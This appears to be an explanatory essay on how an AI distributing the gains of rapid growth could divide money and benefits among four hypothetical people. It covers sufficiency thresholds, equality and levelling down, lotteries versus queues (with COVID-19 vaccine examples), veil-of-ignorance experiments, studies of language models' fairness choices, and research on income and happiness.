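### Should the line rise as AI makes societies richer?

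A government could set the line at a share of the typical income, so that it rose automatically. But whether one person had enough would then depend on what others had, which breaks one of the conditions that Basili and colleagues use. The minimum could also stay permanently out of reach. The AI would never get everyone up to the $4,000 line if the line doubled every year along with the AI's budget, though if it rose by 10 percent a year, the AI would still finish in year 3, with $480 left over.

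In 1983, the economist Amartya Sen suggested a middle position between a fixed poverty line and a relative one. The standard is what people are able to do, which can stay the same while the money needed to meet it rises. For example, a person without a phone may be unable to find work where everyone else has one. If AI systems became the usual way to see a doctor or deal with a government office, people without access to them could fall below the standard even if their incomes didn't change.

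The cost of the same standard could also fall. If AI halved the price of everything the $4,000 line was meant to cover, the line would drop to $2,000. B would already have reached it, and the AI's $3,000 would be exactly enough to bring A up to it in year 1. A distributor could start from a list of capabilities, recalculate its price every year, and leave changes to the list to a slower political process.

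Crisp asked whether the threshold would be higher if the universe contained trillions of beings far better off than anyone on Earth. He was unsure, but his intuition was that eighty years of high-quality life is enough for any being. If AI-driven medicine let some people live to 150, many people who could expect only eighty years would probably not consider that enough.

### When one person is very expensive to help

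Some people have illnesses or injuries that keep them below any plausible minimum, however much others spend on them. If they have absolute priority, nobody above the minimum gets anything. Casal avoids this by asking for "adequate protection" for everyone instead of a guarantee that everyone has enough.

The problem also arises when help is possible but very expensive. Suppose again that getting $1 to A costs $1,000. Bringing A to $4,000 would cost $3.5 million, so C would receive nothing until year 12. Under either the utilitarian or the priority rule, C would receive something in year 3.

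Crisp's exception for trivial benefits would help only for a while. In year 3, the money left after B reached the line would bring A $10, so the AI could spend it on others, including C. In year 6, it would bring A $94, nearly a fifth of A's income. If that is more than trivial, payments to C would stop until year 12. That interruption seems hard to justify.

The philosopher Carl Knight argues that absolute priority is excessive because it ignores the size of the benefits, the number of people who would receive them, and questions of responsibility and desert. Knight suggests that sufficientarians balance the minimum against other considerations. If gains below the line counted ten times as much as gains above it, C would come ahead of A when A cost $1,000 per dollar, but A would come well ahead of C at the original cost of $2. This approach keeps most of the appeal of a minimum, but it looks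 a lot like the priority principle with a sudden drop in the weights at the line.

### What happens to the money above the line?

In year 3, after A and B reach $4,000, the AI has $3,000 left. The negative claim gives no guidance on who should get it, so the AI could give it all to D.

Growth makes this gap much larger. In year 3 the leftover $3,000 is a quarter of the budget, but by year 10 the budget is $1,536,000 and more than 99 percent of it is left over. If D received all of that, D would have about $1.57 million a year while A and B still had $4,000. Someone who accepts the negative claim has no objection to this in itself. In a poor society the claim might apply only to a few luxuries, but after transformative AI it could apply to nearly everything being distributed.

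Frankfurt could still object to the consequences because, as Basili and colleagues note, his view allows a government to reduce inequality as a means to something else. If D used the money to control the government that paid A and B, they might soon fall below $4,000. *Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism* contrasts Frankfurt's dismissal of inequality with two decades of research on its social effects, including its effects on health and trust. Those effects could justify limits on D's share even if keeping people above the line were all that mattered. *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* goes further and argues that sufficientarians should also accept an upper limit on wealth.

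Shields's version avoids the problem by allowing another principle to apply above the threshold. *Why not More Equality?* describes this as being agnostic about the remaining inequality rather than indifferent to it. But an AI has to decide who gets the $3,000, so its instructions would need to include the other principle. If that principle is utilitarian, B gets the whole $3,000 and ends year 3 with $7,000, because A is still expensive to reach and C is already richer. With Brown's continuing priority, A ends with $4,393 and B with $6,213, the same amounts the priority principle would have given them without a threshold. The AI could also divide the money equally among all four.

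## Should everyone receive the same, or an equal chance of going first?

In year 3, after bringing A and B up to $4,000, the AI could split its remaining $3,000 so that all four people receive $600 each. D would then have $40,600, still almost nine times A's $4,600. Egalitarians disagree about whether that counts as equality, because some want people to end up equally well off, while others want everyone to receive the same amount. If a benefit can't be split, such as a single dose of a drug, the most a distributor can offer everyone is an equal chance of getting it.

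### Equal outcomes, shares and chances

Temkin's *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* defends equality of outcomes, the view that it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own. A simple way to measure inequality among the four people is to add up the gaps between every pair of incomes. Spending $100 on A raises A's income by $50 and narrows three gaps by $50 each, which reduces the total by $150. Spending it on B narrows B's gaps with C and D by $100 each but widens the gap with A by $100, which reduces the total by only $100. So A comes first until A's income reaches B's $2,000, which takes the whole $3,000.

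Leximin gives the same result, but the two rules give different results if A becomes harder to reach. Once getting $1 to A costs more than $3, spending on B reduces the gaps more, while leximin still requires helping A. The result also depends on how inequality is measured. The variance of the four incomes falls most if the AI gives the whole $3,000 to B, so an AI told only to "reduce inequality" could reasonably help either A or B.

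Equal shares can also mean either equal amounts received or equal amounts spent. The AI can get $600 to each person by spending $1,200 on A and $600 on each of the others. If it instead spends $750 on each person, A receives only $375. Either way, the AI needs no information about incomes, so it can't make the errors that come with trying to identify the poorest. D doesn't have to gain overall, since a government can send everyone $600 and tax D by more than that.

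To give everyone an equal chance, the AI could draw one name and give that person the whole budget. The average gain in dollars would be the same as under equal spending ($375 for A and $750 for each of the others), but the average gain in wellbeing would be about a third lower, because the winner's last dollar does less good than the first. A lottery makes little sense for money because the AI can divide it.

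The table compares incomes at the end of year 1 under these rules and the earlier ones. The last column shows the four people's total gain in wellbeing, using the logarithm.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Total gain in wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | $1,500 | $3,000 | $8,000 | $40,000 | 1.50 |
| Buchak's weights of 7, 5, 3 and 1 | $1,750 | $2,500 | $8,000 | $40,000 | 1.48 |
| Priority, or Crisp's rule with a $4,000 line | $1,757 | $2,485 | $8,000 | $40,000 | 1.47 |
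| Leximin, largest shortfall first, or smallest gaps | $2,000 | $2,000 | $8,000 | $40,000 | 1.39 |
| Fewest people below $4,000, or smallest total shortfall | $1,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 | $40,000 | 1.39 |
| Equal shares | $1,100 | $2,600 | $8,600 | $40,600 | 1.14 |
| Equal spending | $875 | $2,750 | $8,750 | $40,750 | 0.99 |
| Equal chances, if this person wins | $2,000 | $5,000 | $11,000 | $43,000 | 0.67 on average |

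Equal shares do about three quarters as much good as the utilitarian rule in year 1, but they compare much better with growth. By year 10 they would give A $307,700, only 3 percent less than if everyone's income were equal. A does better under equal shares than under utilitarianism from year 5, and better than under the priority rule from year 8, because both of those rules spend less on A, who is expensive to reach. So the case against equal shares applies mostly to the early years, when the budget is small compared with people's existing incomes.

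### The levelling-down objection

Suppose the AI destroyed $100 of D's income. That would narrow three gaps by $100 each, reducing the total by $300, twice as much as spending $100 on A would. Nobody would gain, yet someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself seems committed to calling this an improvement in at least one way. Parfit named this the levelling-down objection, but Temkin notes that opponents of equality had used it long before.

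A distributor is more likely to withhold something than to destroy it. Suppose four people need a treatment that the AI has developed, which costs $3,000 per person wherever they live. With its growing budget, the AI can treat one of them in year 1, two in year 2 and the last in year 3. If it waited until it could treat all four together, nobody would be treated until year 3. Counting from year 1, they would wait a total of eight years instead of four, and the last person would be treated no sooner.

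In *First Come, First Served?*, John and Millum (2020) describe a similar case with six patients and one donated organ a day. If the hospital uses each organ at once, each patient waits between zero and three days, and the waits total nine days. If it holds organs back so that everyone waits exactly three days, the total doubles. Five patients are worse off and the sixth is no better off. John and Millum conclude that the hospital should not do this for the sake of equality alone.

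Most egalitarians would agree, because they care about wellbeing as well as equality. They can say that equality gives the hospital some reason to hold the organs back, but that the patients' interest in getting better easily outweighs it. Critics deny that there is even some reason to hold them back, since they see nothing good about the delay.

Temkin replies that the critics assume nothing can be worse in any respect unless it is worse for somebody. Many people reject that assumption in other cases. They would think it bad, for instance, if a murderer escaped justice and lived happily ever after, even if punishment would help nobody. This is a reasonable answer to the assumption, but it doesn't show that inequality is bad. Someone can object to the murderer's happiness because it is undeserved, without objecting to a patient who happens to get an organ first.

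Parfit also described egalitarians who object to injustice in how an inequality came about, not to inequality itself. They have no reason to level down if some people get a head start only because supply is limited. They would object if D went first because of knowing the people in charge.

The priority principle may not escape the objection as clearly as it seems to, because we can rewrite its score as a term that depends only on average wellbeing, minus a penalty that grows with inequality. Levelling down reduces that penalty. Whether this makes the outcome "better in one respect" depends partly on what that phrase means. In practice, a prioritarian would never withhold the treatment, since every gain to a person raises the score.

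Some delays can still be justified, because early access can harm the people who don't have it. If university places are limited, an AI tutor might help D's child win a place that would otherwise go to A's child. Holding the tutor back until both families could use it would then benefit A's child, so it would not be levelling down. A cure for cancer is different, since D's recovery takes nothing from A. If a cure could reach cities five years before remote villages, the distributor should release it in the cities without waiting and spend what it can on reaching the villages sooner.

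### A lottery or a queue?

If the AI releases the treatment as soon as it can, someone has to go first. Priority and sufficiency help when people's claims differ, but a distributor will often face thousands of people whose claims are equal, or look equal given what it knows.

John Broome argues that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. If two people have equal claims to one dose, giving it to neither would meet this requirement but waste the dose. A lottery is a compromise that gives each person a chance at the dose, which Broome calls a "surrogate satisfaction" of their claim. *Using a lottery to resolve indeterminacy when allocating resources for drugs* (Bond, Sandman and Gustavsson, 2025) suggests lotteries for a related problem, when officials can't determine which of several expensive drugs for rare diseases they should fund. An AI deciding which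 disease to work on first could face the same difficulty.

Hersch and Rowe argue in *Lotteries, Queues, and Bottlenecks* that the choice between a lottery and a queue depends on whether everyone will eventually be served. They distinguish three situations. In abundance, there is enough for everyone now, so no question of fairness arises. In scarcity, some people will never get the good, so the distributor can only share out chances of getting it. In a bottleneck, everyone will get the good eventually but not all at once, so the distributor only has to decide how to share out the waiting.

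Their main example of scarcity is the US immigration visa. One program offers up to 50,000 visas a year by lottery, and about 13 million people applied in 2020. Hersch and Rowe think the lottery is right because most people in a queue would be waiting for a visa they would never receive. A supermarket checkout is a bottleneck, where everyone is eventually served. A lottery for who gets served would be pointless there, and drawing the next customer at random would make some people wait far longer than others. Repeated draws over years have the same effect. If an annual lottery served a tenth of the people waiting, about 12 percent of the original entrants would still be waiting after 20 years.

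But a queue works only if people arrive at different times. When demand begins all at once, as it did for COVID-19 vaccines, the people with the fastest internet connections are likely to get to the front. In that case, Hersch and Rowe would assign places in the queue by lottery.

John and Millum defend queues more broadly, though they deny that waiting in itself gives anyone a claim. If a government announced that it would soon decide how to distribute a scarce flu drug, people who lined up before the decision would not deserve the drug more for having done so. By the same reasoning, people who signed up early for a company's AI services would have no special claim to the first payments. But once a reasonably fair queue exists, people who follow its rules are entitled to object when others cut in.

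The case for queues then rests on what they achieve. A queue lets a distributor start serving people before it knows who else will come. If each day of waiting is equally bad for everyone, a queue also spreads the waiting more evenly than any other method that doesn't hold supplies back. In the organ example, the six patients wait 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 days. If the third and fifth patients swapped places, the waits would be 0, 1, 3, 2, 0 and 3 days, which is the same total spread less evenly.

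The usual complaint about queues is that rich and well-connected people get into line sooner. John and Millum reply that lotteries have this problem too, since wealthy Americans can improve their odds of a transplant by joining waiting lists in several places. That is true, but a lottery can draw from a list of the whole population, while a queue people must join always favors those who hear about it and are able to join. In rural Togo, where far fewer women than men owned a phone, a queue joined by phone would have started out heavily biased against women.

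Lotteries and waiting lists can also produce identical results. In *Design of Lotteries and Waitlists for Affordable Housing Allocation*, Arnosti and Shi show this in a model of a city that fills new buildings either by a separate lottery for each or from a waiting list on which anyone who refuses an apartment loses their place. In both systems, people facing long odds accept apartments that hardly suit them. Giving each applicant one lottery number for all the buildings produces better matches, because people with good numbers can wait for an apartment that suits them. But when many applicants have little need, separate lotteries reach the neediest more often, because the neediest applicants enter more of them.

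An AI distributing several benefits to the same people would have another reason to hold a separate lottery for each. If it used one order for five benefits, a quarter of the population would be in the last quarter for all five. With five independent lotteries, about one person in a thousand would be.

### Are the benefits of AI a bottleneck?

There will probably be enough cash and most medicine for everyone eventually, if output grows nearly as fast as the forecasts suggest. Most demand would begin at once, so the fairest way to order people with equal claims would be a single draw for places in line, with people who are born or fall ill later joining at the end. Other goods will stay scarce however rich the world becomes, because a given beach has room for only so many houses and only one person can have the fastest car.

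Whether a case is a bottleneck also depends on a forecast of future supply. Hersch and Rowe judge this from the distributor's point of view, because the distributor probably knows more about future supply than the people waiting. But if a company promised to serve everyone by year 6 and stopped in year 3, the people at the end of the line would have been facing scarcity all along. They would have good reason to want an enforceable guarantee at the start, such as a legal right to a later payment.

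MacKay, in *How does scarcity inform ethical withholding of treatment?*, applies a similar test to real payments. In 2010 Zambia's government began paying grants to families with young children in three of its poorest districts, and researchers randomly chose which communities would start later. MacKay thinks such a lottery is fair if everyone in it has an equally strong claim, nobody outside it has a claim as strong, and nobody waits longer than the shortage requires. There was a good case that Zambia's lottery was fair, since 95 percent of eligible households were below the national line for extreme poverty and the ministry lacked the capacity to pay them all. It would have been unfair to keep some communities waiting just to finish the study.

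The case is different if some people die waiting, because the good is then scarce for them, and their place in line decides whether they get it at all. Suppose each of the four people has a 10 percent chance of dying in any year without the $3,000 treatment. If the AI treats people as soon as it can, the expected number of deaths is 0.37. If it waits until it can treat all the survivors together, the expected number is 0.66. Withholding the treatment for the sake of equality is therefore much harder to defend than withholding a cash bonus.

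The AI should still use lotteries, but it should sort people by urgency first and draw lots only among those at similar risk. John and Millum point out that a queue still spreads benefits most evenly if everyone's prospects are about the same when they join. When prospects differ, an equal chance of going first can be a very bad rule. If A's risk of dying is 40 percent a year and everyone else's is 2 percent, a random order leads to 0.41 expected deaths, while treating A first leads to 0.08. Some losses short of death also justify an earlier place, such as that of a six-year-old who would miss most of what a good school could offer by waiting ten years.

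### How the vaccine phases worked

The United States tried something like this in 2021. An advisory committee to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended vaccinating people in phases, beginning with health care workers and residents of long-term care homes. Frontline essential workers and people aged 75 and over came next, followed by people aged 65 to 74, younger people with high-risk conditions and other essential workers.

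In *Errors in Converting Principles to Protocols*, Parker, Persad and Peek (2022) accept the committee's principles of maximizing benefits, promoting justice and reducing health inequities, but argue that its phases violated them. The committee defined health care workers so broadly that the group came to about 21 million people, including laboratory researchers who never met a patient. In January 2021 more than half of the distributed doses were sitting in freezers. This had many logistical causes, but Parker and colleagues think reserving doses for such a large group was an important one. Vaccinations rose immediately after the federal government told states to include everyone aged 65 and over.

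Those idle doses were an accidental form of levelling down, because nobody at the front of the line gained from them and people further back could have used them. A distributor with strict phases needs a rule for moving on when the current group is slow to come forward.

The cutoff at 75 was easy to check but crude. About half of the people who died before vaccines arrived were under 75, and a healthy 75-year-old would have gone ahead of a 73-year-old with diabetes and heart failure. The cutoff also favored White Americans, 10 percent of whom had reached 75, compared with under 5 percent of minorities. Most states used 65 instead.

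The federal government divided vaccine doses among states by population, which is an equal-shares rule, even while infections surged in only some of them. *Ethical allocation of scarce vaccine doses* argues that this kind of two-stage method neither puts need first nor treats equal people equally. Suppose two states each have a million people and receive 100,000 doses, but one has 200,000 elderly residents and the other has 100,000. The second state can vaccinate all its elderly and move on to younger people while half the elderly in the first state are still waiting.

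The phases also covered between 24 million and 129 million people each, and the committee said little about the order within them. Many health departments served whoever came first, often through online booking, which favored people with free time and good internet access. Parker and colleagues would have enrolled everyone automatically, drawn lots within each phase, and contacted people when their turn came. Hersch and Rowe recommend something similar when demand begins all at once.

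### Weighting the draw

Phases give absolute priority to one group over the next, even when their claims are nearly equal. *Weighted Lotteries and the Allocation of Scarce Medications for Covid-19* (Jansen and Wall, 2021) instead proposes giving people chances in proportion to the strength of their claims. In its illustration, every eligible patient gets ten marbles in an urn. Essential workers get fifty more, people likely to benefit most get up to twenty more, and people from disadvantaged groups and those who took part in the research get ten more each. A disadvantaged essential worker among those likely to benefit most could have ninety marbles, nine times the basic chance. Jansen and Wall accept that a small group, such as irreplaceable health workers, might still go first without a draw.

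Fumagalli (2021), in *We Should Not Use Randomization Procedures to Allocate Scarce Life-Saving Resources*, argues that decision-makers should usually give such resources directly to the people with the strongest claims. A weighted lottery would sometimes put someone with a weaker claim first. In the example, if the AI gave out tickets in inverse proportion to income, A would have 80, B 20, C 5 and D 1. A would have about a 75 percent chance of going first, but D would go first about one time in a hundred, despite having 80 times A's income.

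Jansen and Wall would say that this respects D's claim. Their argument is strongest when there isn't enough for everyone, because strict tiers then leave some people with no chance. It is weaker in a bottleneck, where D will be served anyway and would lose only time by waiting behind A. For AI benefits, clear differences in need therefore seem a good reason for strict tiers, and weights are more useful where the differences are small or the distributor is unsure of them.

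*Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* (McCreary, Essien and colleagues, 2023) describes a lottery that a Pennsylvania health system ran in the winter of 2021–22. The system had 450 courses of a preventive drug for 10,834 patients with severely weakened immune systems. Staff identified the patients from medical records, so nobody had to apply, and entered people from disadvantaged neighborhoods twice. Those people made up 16.6 percent of the pool and won 29.1 percent of the first draw, close to the 28.5 percent that double entry would produce on average. The system repeated the lottery about every two weeks as supplies arrived and eventually offered the drug to everyone in the pool, so the lottery decided only the order in which patients were offered it.

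Only 125 of the 450 lottery winners received the drug. Another 181 declined it, and staff couldn't reach 86. Winners from disadvantaged neighborhoods were as likely as other winners to receive it, so the weighting doubled their rate of treatment, from 1 percent to 2 percent of the pool. But only 3 of the 41 Black winners received the drug, compared with 118 of the 402 White winners. This large gap remained even though the health system had placed clinics near disadvantaged neighborhoods, arranged transport for some patients and written its explanations in plain language. An AI that counted how many Black patients were offered the drug, instead of how many received it, would have judged the lottery a success for them.

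Lotteries are also unpopular. Thomas, Roope and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery or Triage?*, asked 15,380 people in 14 countries about a clinic with 1,000 nurses and 500 vaccine doses. Half of them rated a lottery on a scale from 0 to 100, and the other half rated a committee of expert physicians. The lottery averaged 37 and the committee 61. The committee scored higher in every country, although ratings of the lottery ranged from 21 in Chile to 62 in India. The wording somewhat favored the committee, because it described experts picking the nurses they believed would benefit most, without mentioning how hard it would be to identify them among 1,000. The nurses left out were also not promised a dose later, so the survey is better evidence of attitudes to scarcity than of attitudes to a lottery that only decides who goes first.

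## What rule do people choose when an AI does the distributing?

If A, B, C and D each voted for the rule that paid them most in year 1, A would choose leximin, B would choose the rule that leaves the fewest people below $4,000, and C and D would choose equal spending. John Rawls proposed a thought experiment in which people choose the rules for their society behind a "veil of ignorance". As *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* explains, they don't know their own social status, race, gender, assets or abilities, so they can't favor themselves in this way.

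Rawls and John Harsanyi drew opposite conclusions from this idea. Harsanyi assumed that you would have an equal chance of being anyone, so you would want the highest average wellbeing and would choose the utilitarian split of the first $3,000. Rawls thought that you would have no basis for estimating your chances and would be choosing for your whole life, so you would make the worst position as good as possible. You would therefore choose leximin, which leaves A with more. Harsanyi objected that anyone who always guarded against the worst possible outcome could never cross a street.

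Experiments can't tell us which of them reasoned correctly, but they can show what people choose when someone puts them in roughly this position.

### The harvesting game

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose a rule for an AI that could help some members of a group more than others. They recruited 2,508 people in the United Kingdom for five online studies and analyzed the choices of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant harvested trees alongside three other players, who were really bots, in four fields that ranged from sparse to dense. Larger harvests earned larger bonuses, up to £1.50.

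An AI assistant would also harvest trees for the players, following one of two rules. It could collect as many trees as possible, which meant working in the dense fields and helping players who were already ahead, or it could help the most disadvantaged players. Some participants chose the rule before learning which field they had, and the rest chose afterward.

People behind the veil chose to help the worst-off more often than people who knew their field. A chart in Gabriel and McKee's *How can we build human values into AI?* (2023), a summary of the research, puts the share behind the veil at almost 75 percent. The chart's description gives two inconsistent figures for people who knew their field: about half that share, and almost 25 percent. Weidinger and colleagues report odds ratios of 2.6 and 2.2 in their two largest studies. An odds ratio of 2.6 would raise a share of 50 percent to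 72 percent. The first study's odds ratio was 9.3, but with only 209 people in the analysis, the plausible range ran from 2.7 to 37.6.

In the fourth study, the veil still made a difference even though participants knew that the other players were bots. That is odd if people were choosing out of concern for others, since a bot has nothing to gain. In the fifth study, the researchers labeled the rules "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed only bar charts of the results. They found no significant effect, although Gabriel and McKee describe the pattern as consistent across all five studies. The fifth study was small and may have missed a real effect. It is also possible that the words "most disadvantaged" had influenced people in the other four.

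Weidinger and colleagues think people behind the veil cared mainly about fairness, not about avoiding risk. In the first study, mentions of fairness in people's explanations accounted for 51 percent of the variation in their choices, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 percent and political views for even less. But participants wrote their explanations after choosing, and someone who has just chosen to help the worst-off will naturally call it fair, so the comparison probably overstates how much fairness influenced the choice.

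After the game, the researchers randomly gave each person a new field and asked which rule they would want in a hypothetical next round. The most informative answers came from people whose first choice had helped them but no longer would. The table shows how many of them repeated their choice in the second study.

| First choice | New field | Repeated it, if they first chose behind the veil | Repeated it, if they first chose knowing their field |
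|---|---|---|---|
| Help the worst-off | Dense | 66% | 30% |
| Collect the most trees | Sparse | 29% | 33% |

Part of the gap in the first row comes from who was in each group. People who knew they had a sparse field could choose to help the worst-off for selfish reasons, so we should expect them to drop that rule once they moved to a dense field. Still, two thirds of the veil group kept a rule that would now cost them money, at least hypothetically.

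The rule of collecting the most trees maximizes output and ignores how much good the output does, so someone can vote against it and still favor utilitarianism. In the four-person example, an AI that maximized dollars received would spend nothing on A, who is expensive to reach, while a utilitarian would start with A. So the game shows that people behind a veil will give up some total output to help the worst-off, but not whether they would prefer the utilitarian split, the priority rule or leximin.

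### A floor, then the highest average

Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer ran an experiment that gave people more rules to choose from. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment and repeats it with AI systems. In the original, students in 34 groups of five could choose to maximize the lowest income, to maximize the average, to maximize the average above a guaranteed floor, or to maximize the average while limiting the gap between top and bottom. Each group had to agree unanimously. The students knew that a random draw would assign them an income class, which would affect their pay. They received $1 for every $10,000 of income in the practice rounds, and the stakes were higher for the group decision.

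Twenty-three groups chose to maximize average income while guaranteeing a minimum. Only one chose to maximize the lowest income, the rule Rawls would have predicted, and only one chose simply to maximize the average. Two chose to limit the gap between incomes, and seven couldn't agree. This result is less damaging to Harsanyi than to Rawls. Someone who wants the highest average wellbeing, and who thinks a dollar matters more to the poor, also has a reason to insure against a very low income.

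The result is compatible with the harvesting game, because someone who wants a floor would probably choose to help the worst-off if the only alternative were maximizing the total.

The students' favorite rule resembles the sufficiency principle, and it also leaves open who should get the remaining money once everyone has reached the floor. Once A had reached a $1,000 floor, the AI could give the rest of the first year's money to B or to D, because either would raise average income by the same amount. The students could propose other rules, but none came up with a new one, perhaps because the experiment never made them choose between paying someone like B and someone like D.

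### A rule learned from votes

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, had an AI design the rule itself. Four players each received some coins and decided how many to put into a shared fund, which grew by 60 percent before a rule divided it among them. One player started each round with 10 coins, while the other three started with between 2 and 10. Suppose the rich player puts in 5 of 10 coins and three poor players each put in both of their 2 coins. The fund grows from 11 to 17.6 coins, and three standard rules would divide it like this:

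| Rule | Rich player receives | Each poor player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted, then trained an AI to find the rule that would win the most votes from these simulated players. When real people tried the AI's rule and a rival, 66 percent preferred the AI's rule to the equal split and 61 percent preferred it to payment by coins contributed. A smaller majority, 54.5 percent, preferred it to payment by fraction contributed, and that lead disappeared when starting incomes were most unequal. The AI's rule also won 63 percent of votes against human referees who had trained for about an hour and earned money for each vote.

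The AI's rule mostly rewarded players for the fraction of their coins they contributed, but returned almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. So the players seem to have wanted a rule that made up for starting with less and punished free riding.

Koster and colleagues trained a second AI on simulated players who cared only about their own returns. When starting incomes were unequal, this AI paid mostly the three poorer players, who could outvote the rich one. But when real people played, the rich players stopped contributing, which left less for everyone, and 57 percent of people preferred the first AI's rule. An AI distributor would need to anticipate such reactions wherever it depends on people to keep working or investing. The penalty for free riding is harder to apply to an economy in which AI does nearly all the work, because many people would have nothing to contribute.

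### What do language models choose?

Researchers have also studied how language models divide things when nobody gives them a rule. The answer depends heavily on the task.

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, had 20 models assign questions to 12 smaller models and treated each assignment as a job opportunity. They scored equality from 0 to 1, where 1 means every smaller model gets the same number of jobs. The 20 models scored between 0.42 and 0.64, while random assignment scored 0.82. Shi and colleagues call this a utilitarian tendency. But the most efficient model achieved only a little over half the efficiency of a simple rule that picked from the best performers, so the models gave up a lot of equality for modest efficiency. The task is also a poor guide to how a model would distribute income, since a manager who gives most of the math problems to the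 best mathematician may still think everyone should be paid the same.

When the researchers limited one model, DeepSeek-V3, to a single sentence of reasoning, its equality score fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Promising rewards for equality or threatening penalties for inequality raised the scores of ten models by an average of 0.08. The length limit's effect is more worrying, because a model that responds to a penalty may just be following its instructions.

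*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) tested four models from 2024 on dividing goods that people valued differently. In one case, only one division left everyone equally satisfied. People proposed it 33 percent of the time, GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts, and the other three models never did. But when given a menu of divisions, GPT-4o chose the equally satisfying one more than 60 percent of the time in every case, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually chose it too. When proposing divisions themselves, the models often gave each item to someone who valued it highly, which rarely leaves everyone equally satisfied. These proposals may therefore reveal more about how the models searched for an answer than about which answer they thought was fair. The order in which the prompt listed the people or goods also affected the results.

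Newer models are still sensitive to how the question is worded. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, told models that they had received a share of some treasure and asked for their reaction. The models' judgments followed much the same pattern whether the story was about pirates or refugees. But the researchers examined the reasoning of three models and found that they applied standards of fairness when asked whether a share was acceptable, and focused on their own payoff when asked whether they wanted to swap. Models were also stricter than people about what counted as fair, and almost never agreed to a swap that would help someone else but leave them worse off.

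Deck and colleagues ran Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment with groups of AI agents. The main version used Google's Gemini models, and the other versions changed either the models or the language.

| Groups | Highest average above a floor | Highest minimum | Another rule | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 23 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Gemini models, main version | 29 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Other US models | 21 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
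| Chinese models | 15 | 14 | 0 | 4 |
| Agents working in Spanish | 17 | 0 | 2 | 15 |

Gemini's results match the students', but this is weak evidence that they reason alike, because the models may well have read about the original experiment. The differences between versions of the experiment matter more for a distributor. With Chinese models, Rawls's rule became almost as popular as the floor, and in Spanish, nearly half of the groups failed to agree on a rule.

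*Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the opposite problem. GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok divided social budgets consistently but adjusted too little for the differences between Spain and Germany. They favored issues prominent in public debate, such as housing, over pensions and health care. Rewording can have much larger effects on other kinds of decisions. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), 82 models answered two logically equivalent versions of a voting problem. They chose one of the options 4 percent of the time in one version and 69 percent of the time in the other.

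### Why should it matter what people choose?

Most people could favor an unjust rule, so none of these votes shows that a rule is right. The votes also may not predict what people would want from a real distributor, because someone with £1.50 at stake might be more generous, or less cautious, than someone whose livelihood depended on the result. The harvesting game's players lived in the United Kingdom, and Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students came from Poland, Canada and the United States, so few, if any, people as poor as A took part. In *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (Nautilus, 2023), Weidinger and Gabriel call their work a proof of concept and say that choosing principles for AI also requires democratic legitimacy.

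The experiments also leave out delayed help and ownership of the AI. Players whom the AI didn't help in the harvesting game never got that help later, whereas people at the back of a line for AI benefits may only have to wait. That should make it easier for the better-off to accept going last. But nobody in the game owned the AI. An owner asked to share its output might feel entitled to refuse, and Weidinger and colleagues say future experiments should test ownership.

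In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel (2022) offers a reason to care whether people agree on a rule, even if their agreement doesn't prove the rule is correct. People will continue to disagree about what a good society looks like, and AI systems increasingly affect who gets loans, housing and welfare. Following Rawls, Gabriel argues that people must be able to know the principles behind such systems and accept them despite their different moral beliefs. A company's private goals alone would not justify a rule that governs everyone's share.

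If a distributor needs a rule that people who disagree can all live with, the experiments can help by showing which rules people accept and whether they still accept them after learning their position. Unanimous agreement is better evidence of this than a majority vote, since a rule that wins 54.5 percent of the vote may be unacceptable to many of the other voters. By that standard, a guaranteed floor has the best support of the rules people have tried. Yet a fifth of the student groups couldn't agree on any rule, and people can accept a rule in an experiment without having good reason to. Someone who thinks the owners of AI owe nothing to anyone might reject even a floor.

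Gabriel's requirement also counts against leaving the choice to a language model's judgment. People can't know and accept a rule in advance if the model might apply a different one when someone rephrases the request. The rule that Koster and colleagues' AI learned meets the requirement better, because a simple chart can show what each player would receive for each level of contribution.

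## How much does extra money improve lives at different incomes?

The example of A, B, C and D assumes that wellbeing is the logarithm of income, so an extra dollar adds 80 times as much to the wellbeing of A, who has $500 a year, as to that of D, who has $40,000. Researchers have tested this assumption by comparing the happiness of people with different incomes, and by giving people money and asking how they felt afterward.

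### Does happiness level off?

Some surveys ask people how satisfied they are with their lives as a whole, and others ask how they feel from day to day. Life satisfaction keeps rising with income, but researchers have disagreed about whether daily happiness does too. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton found that Americans' daily happiness stopped improving at about $75,000 a year. *Experienced well-being rises with income* (Killingsworth, 2021) found no such limit.

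The two sides then worked together to find out why they disagreed. In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) reanalyzed 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed American adults, whose phones had prompted them about three times a day to rate how they felt. On average, happiness rose in a straight line with the logarithm of household income. Happiness leveled off above $100,000 only among the least happy 15 to 20 percent, perhaps because more money does little to relieve bereavement or depression. Among the happiest 30 percent, it rose faster above $100,000 than below. The 2010 survey had asked yes-or-no questions that most people answered positively, so it could detect unhappiness but not distinguish fairly happy people from very happy ones.

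A straight line against the logarithm of income is the same curve the example uses, so an extra dollar does a tenth as much at $200,000 as at $20,000. The result is easily misread as showing that money matters as much to the rich as to the poor.

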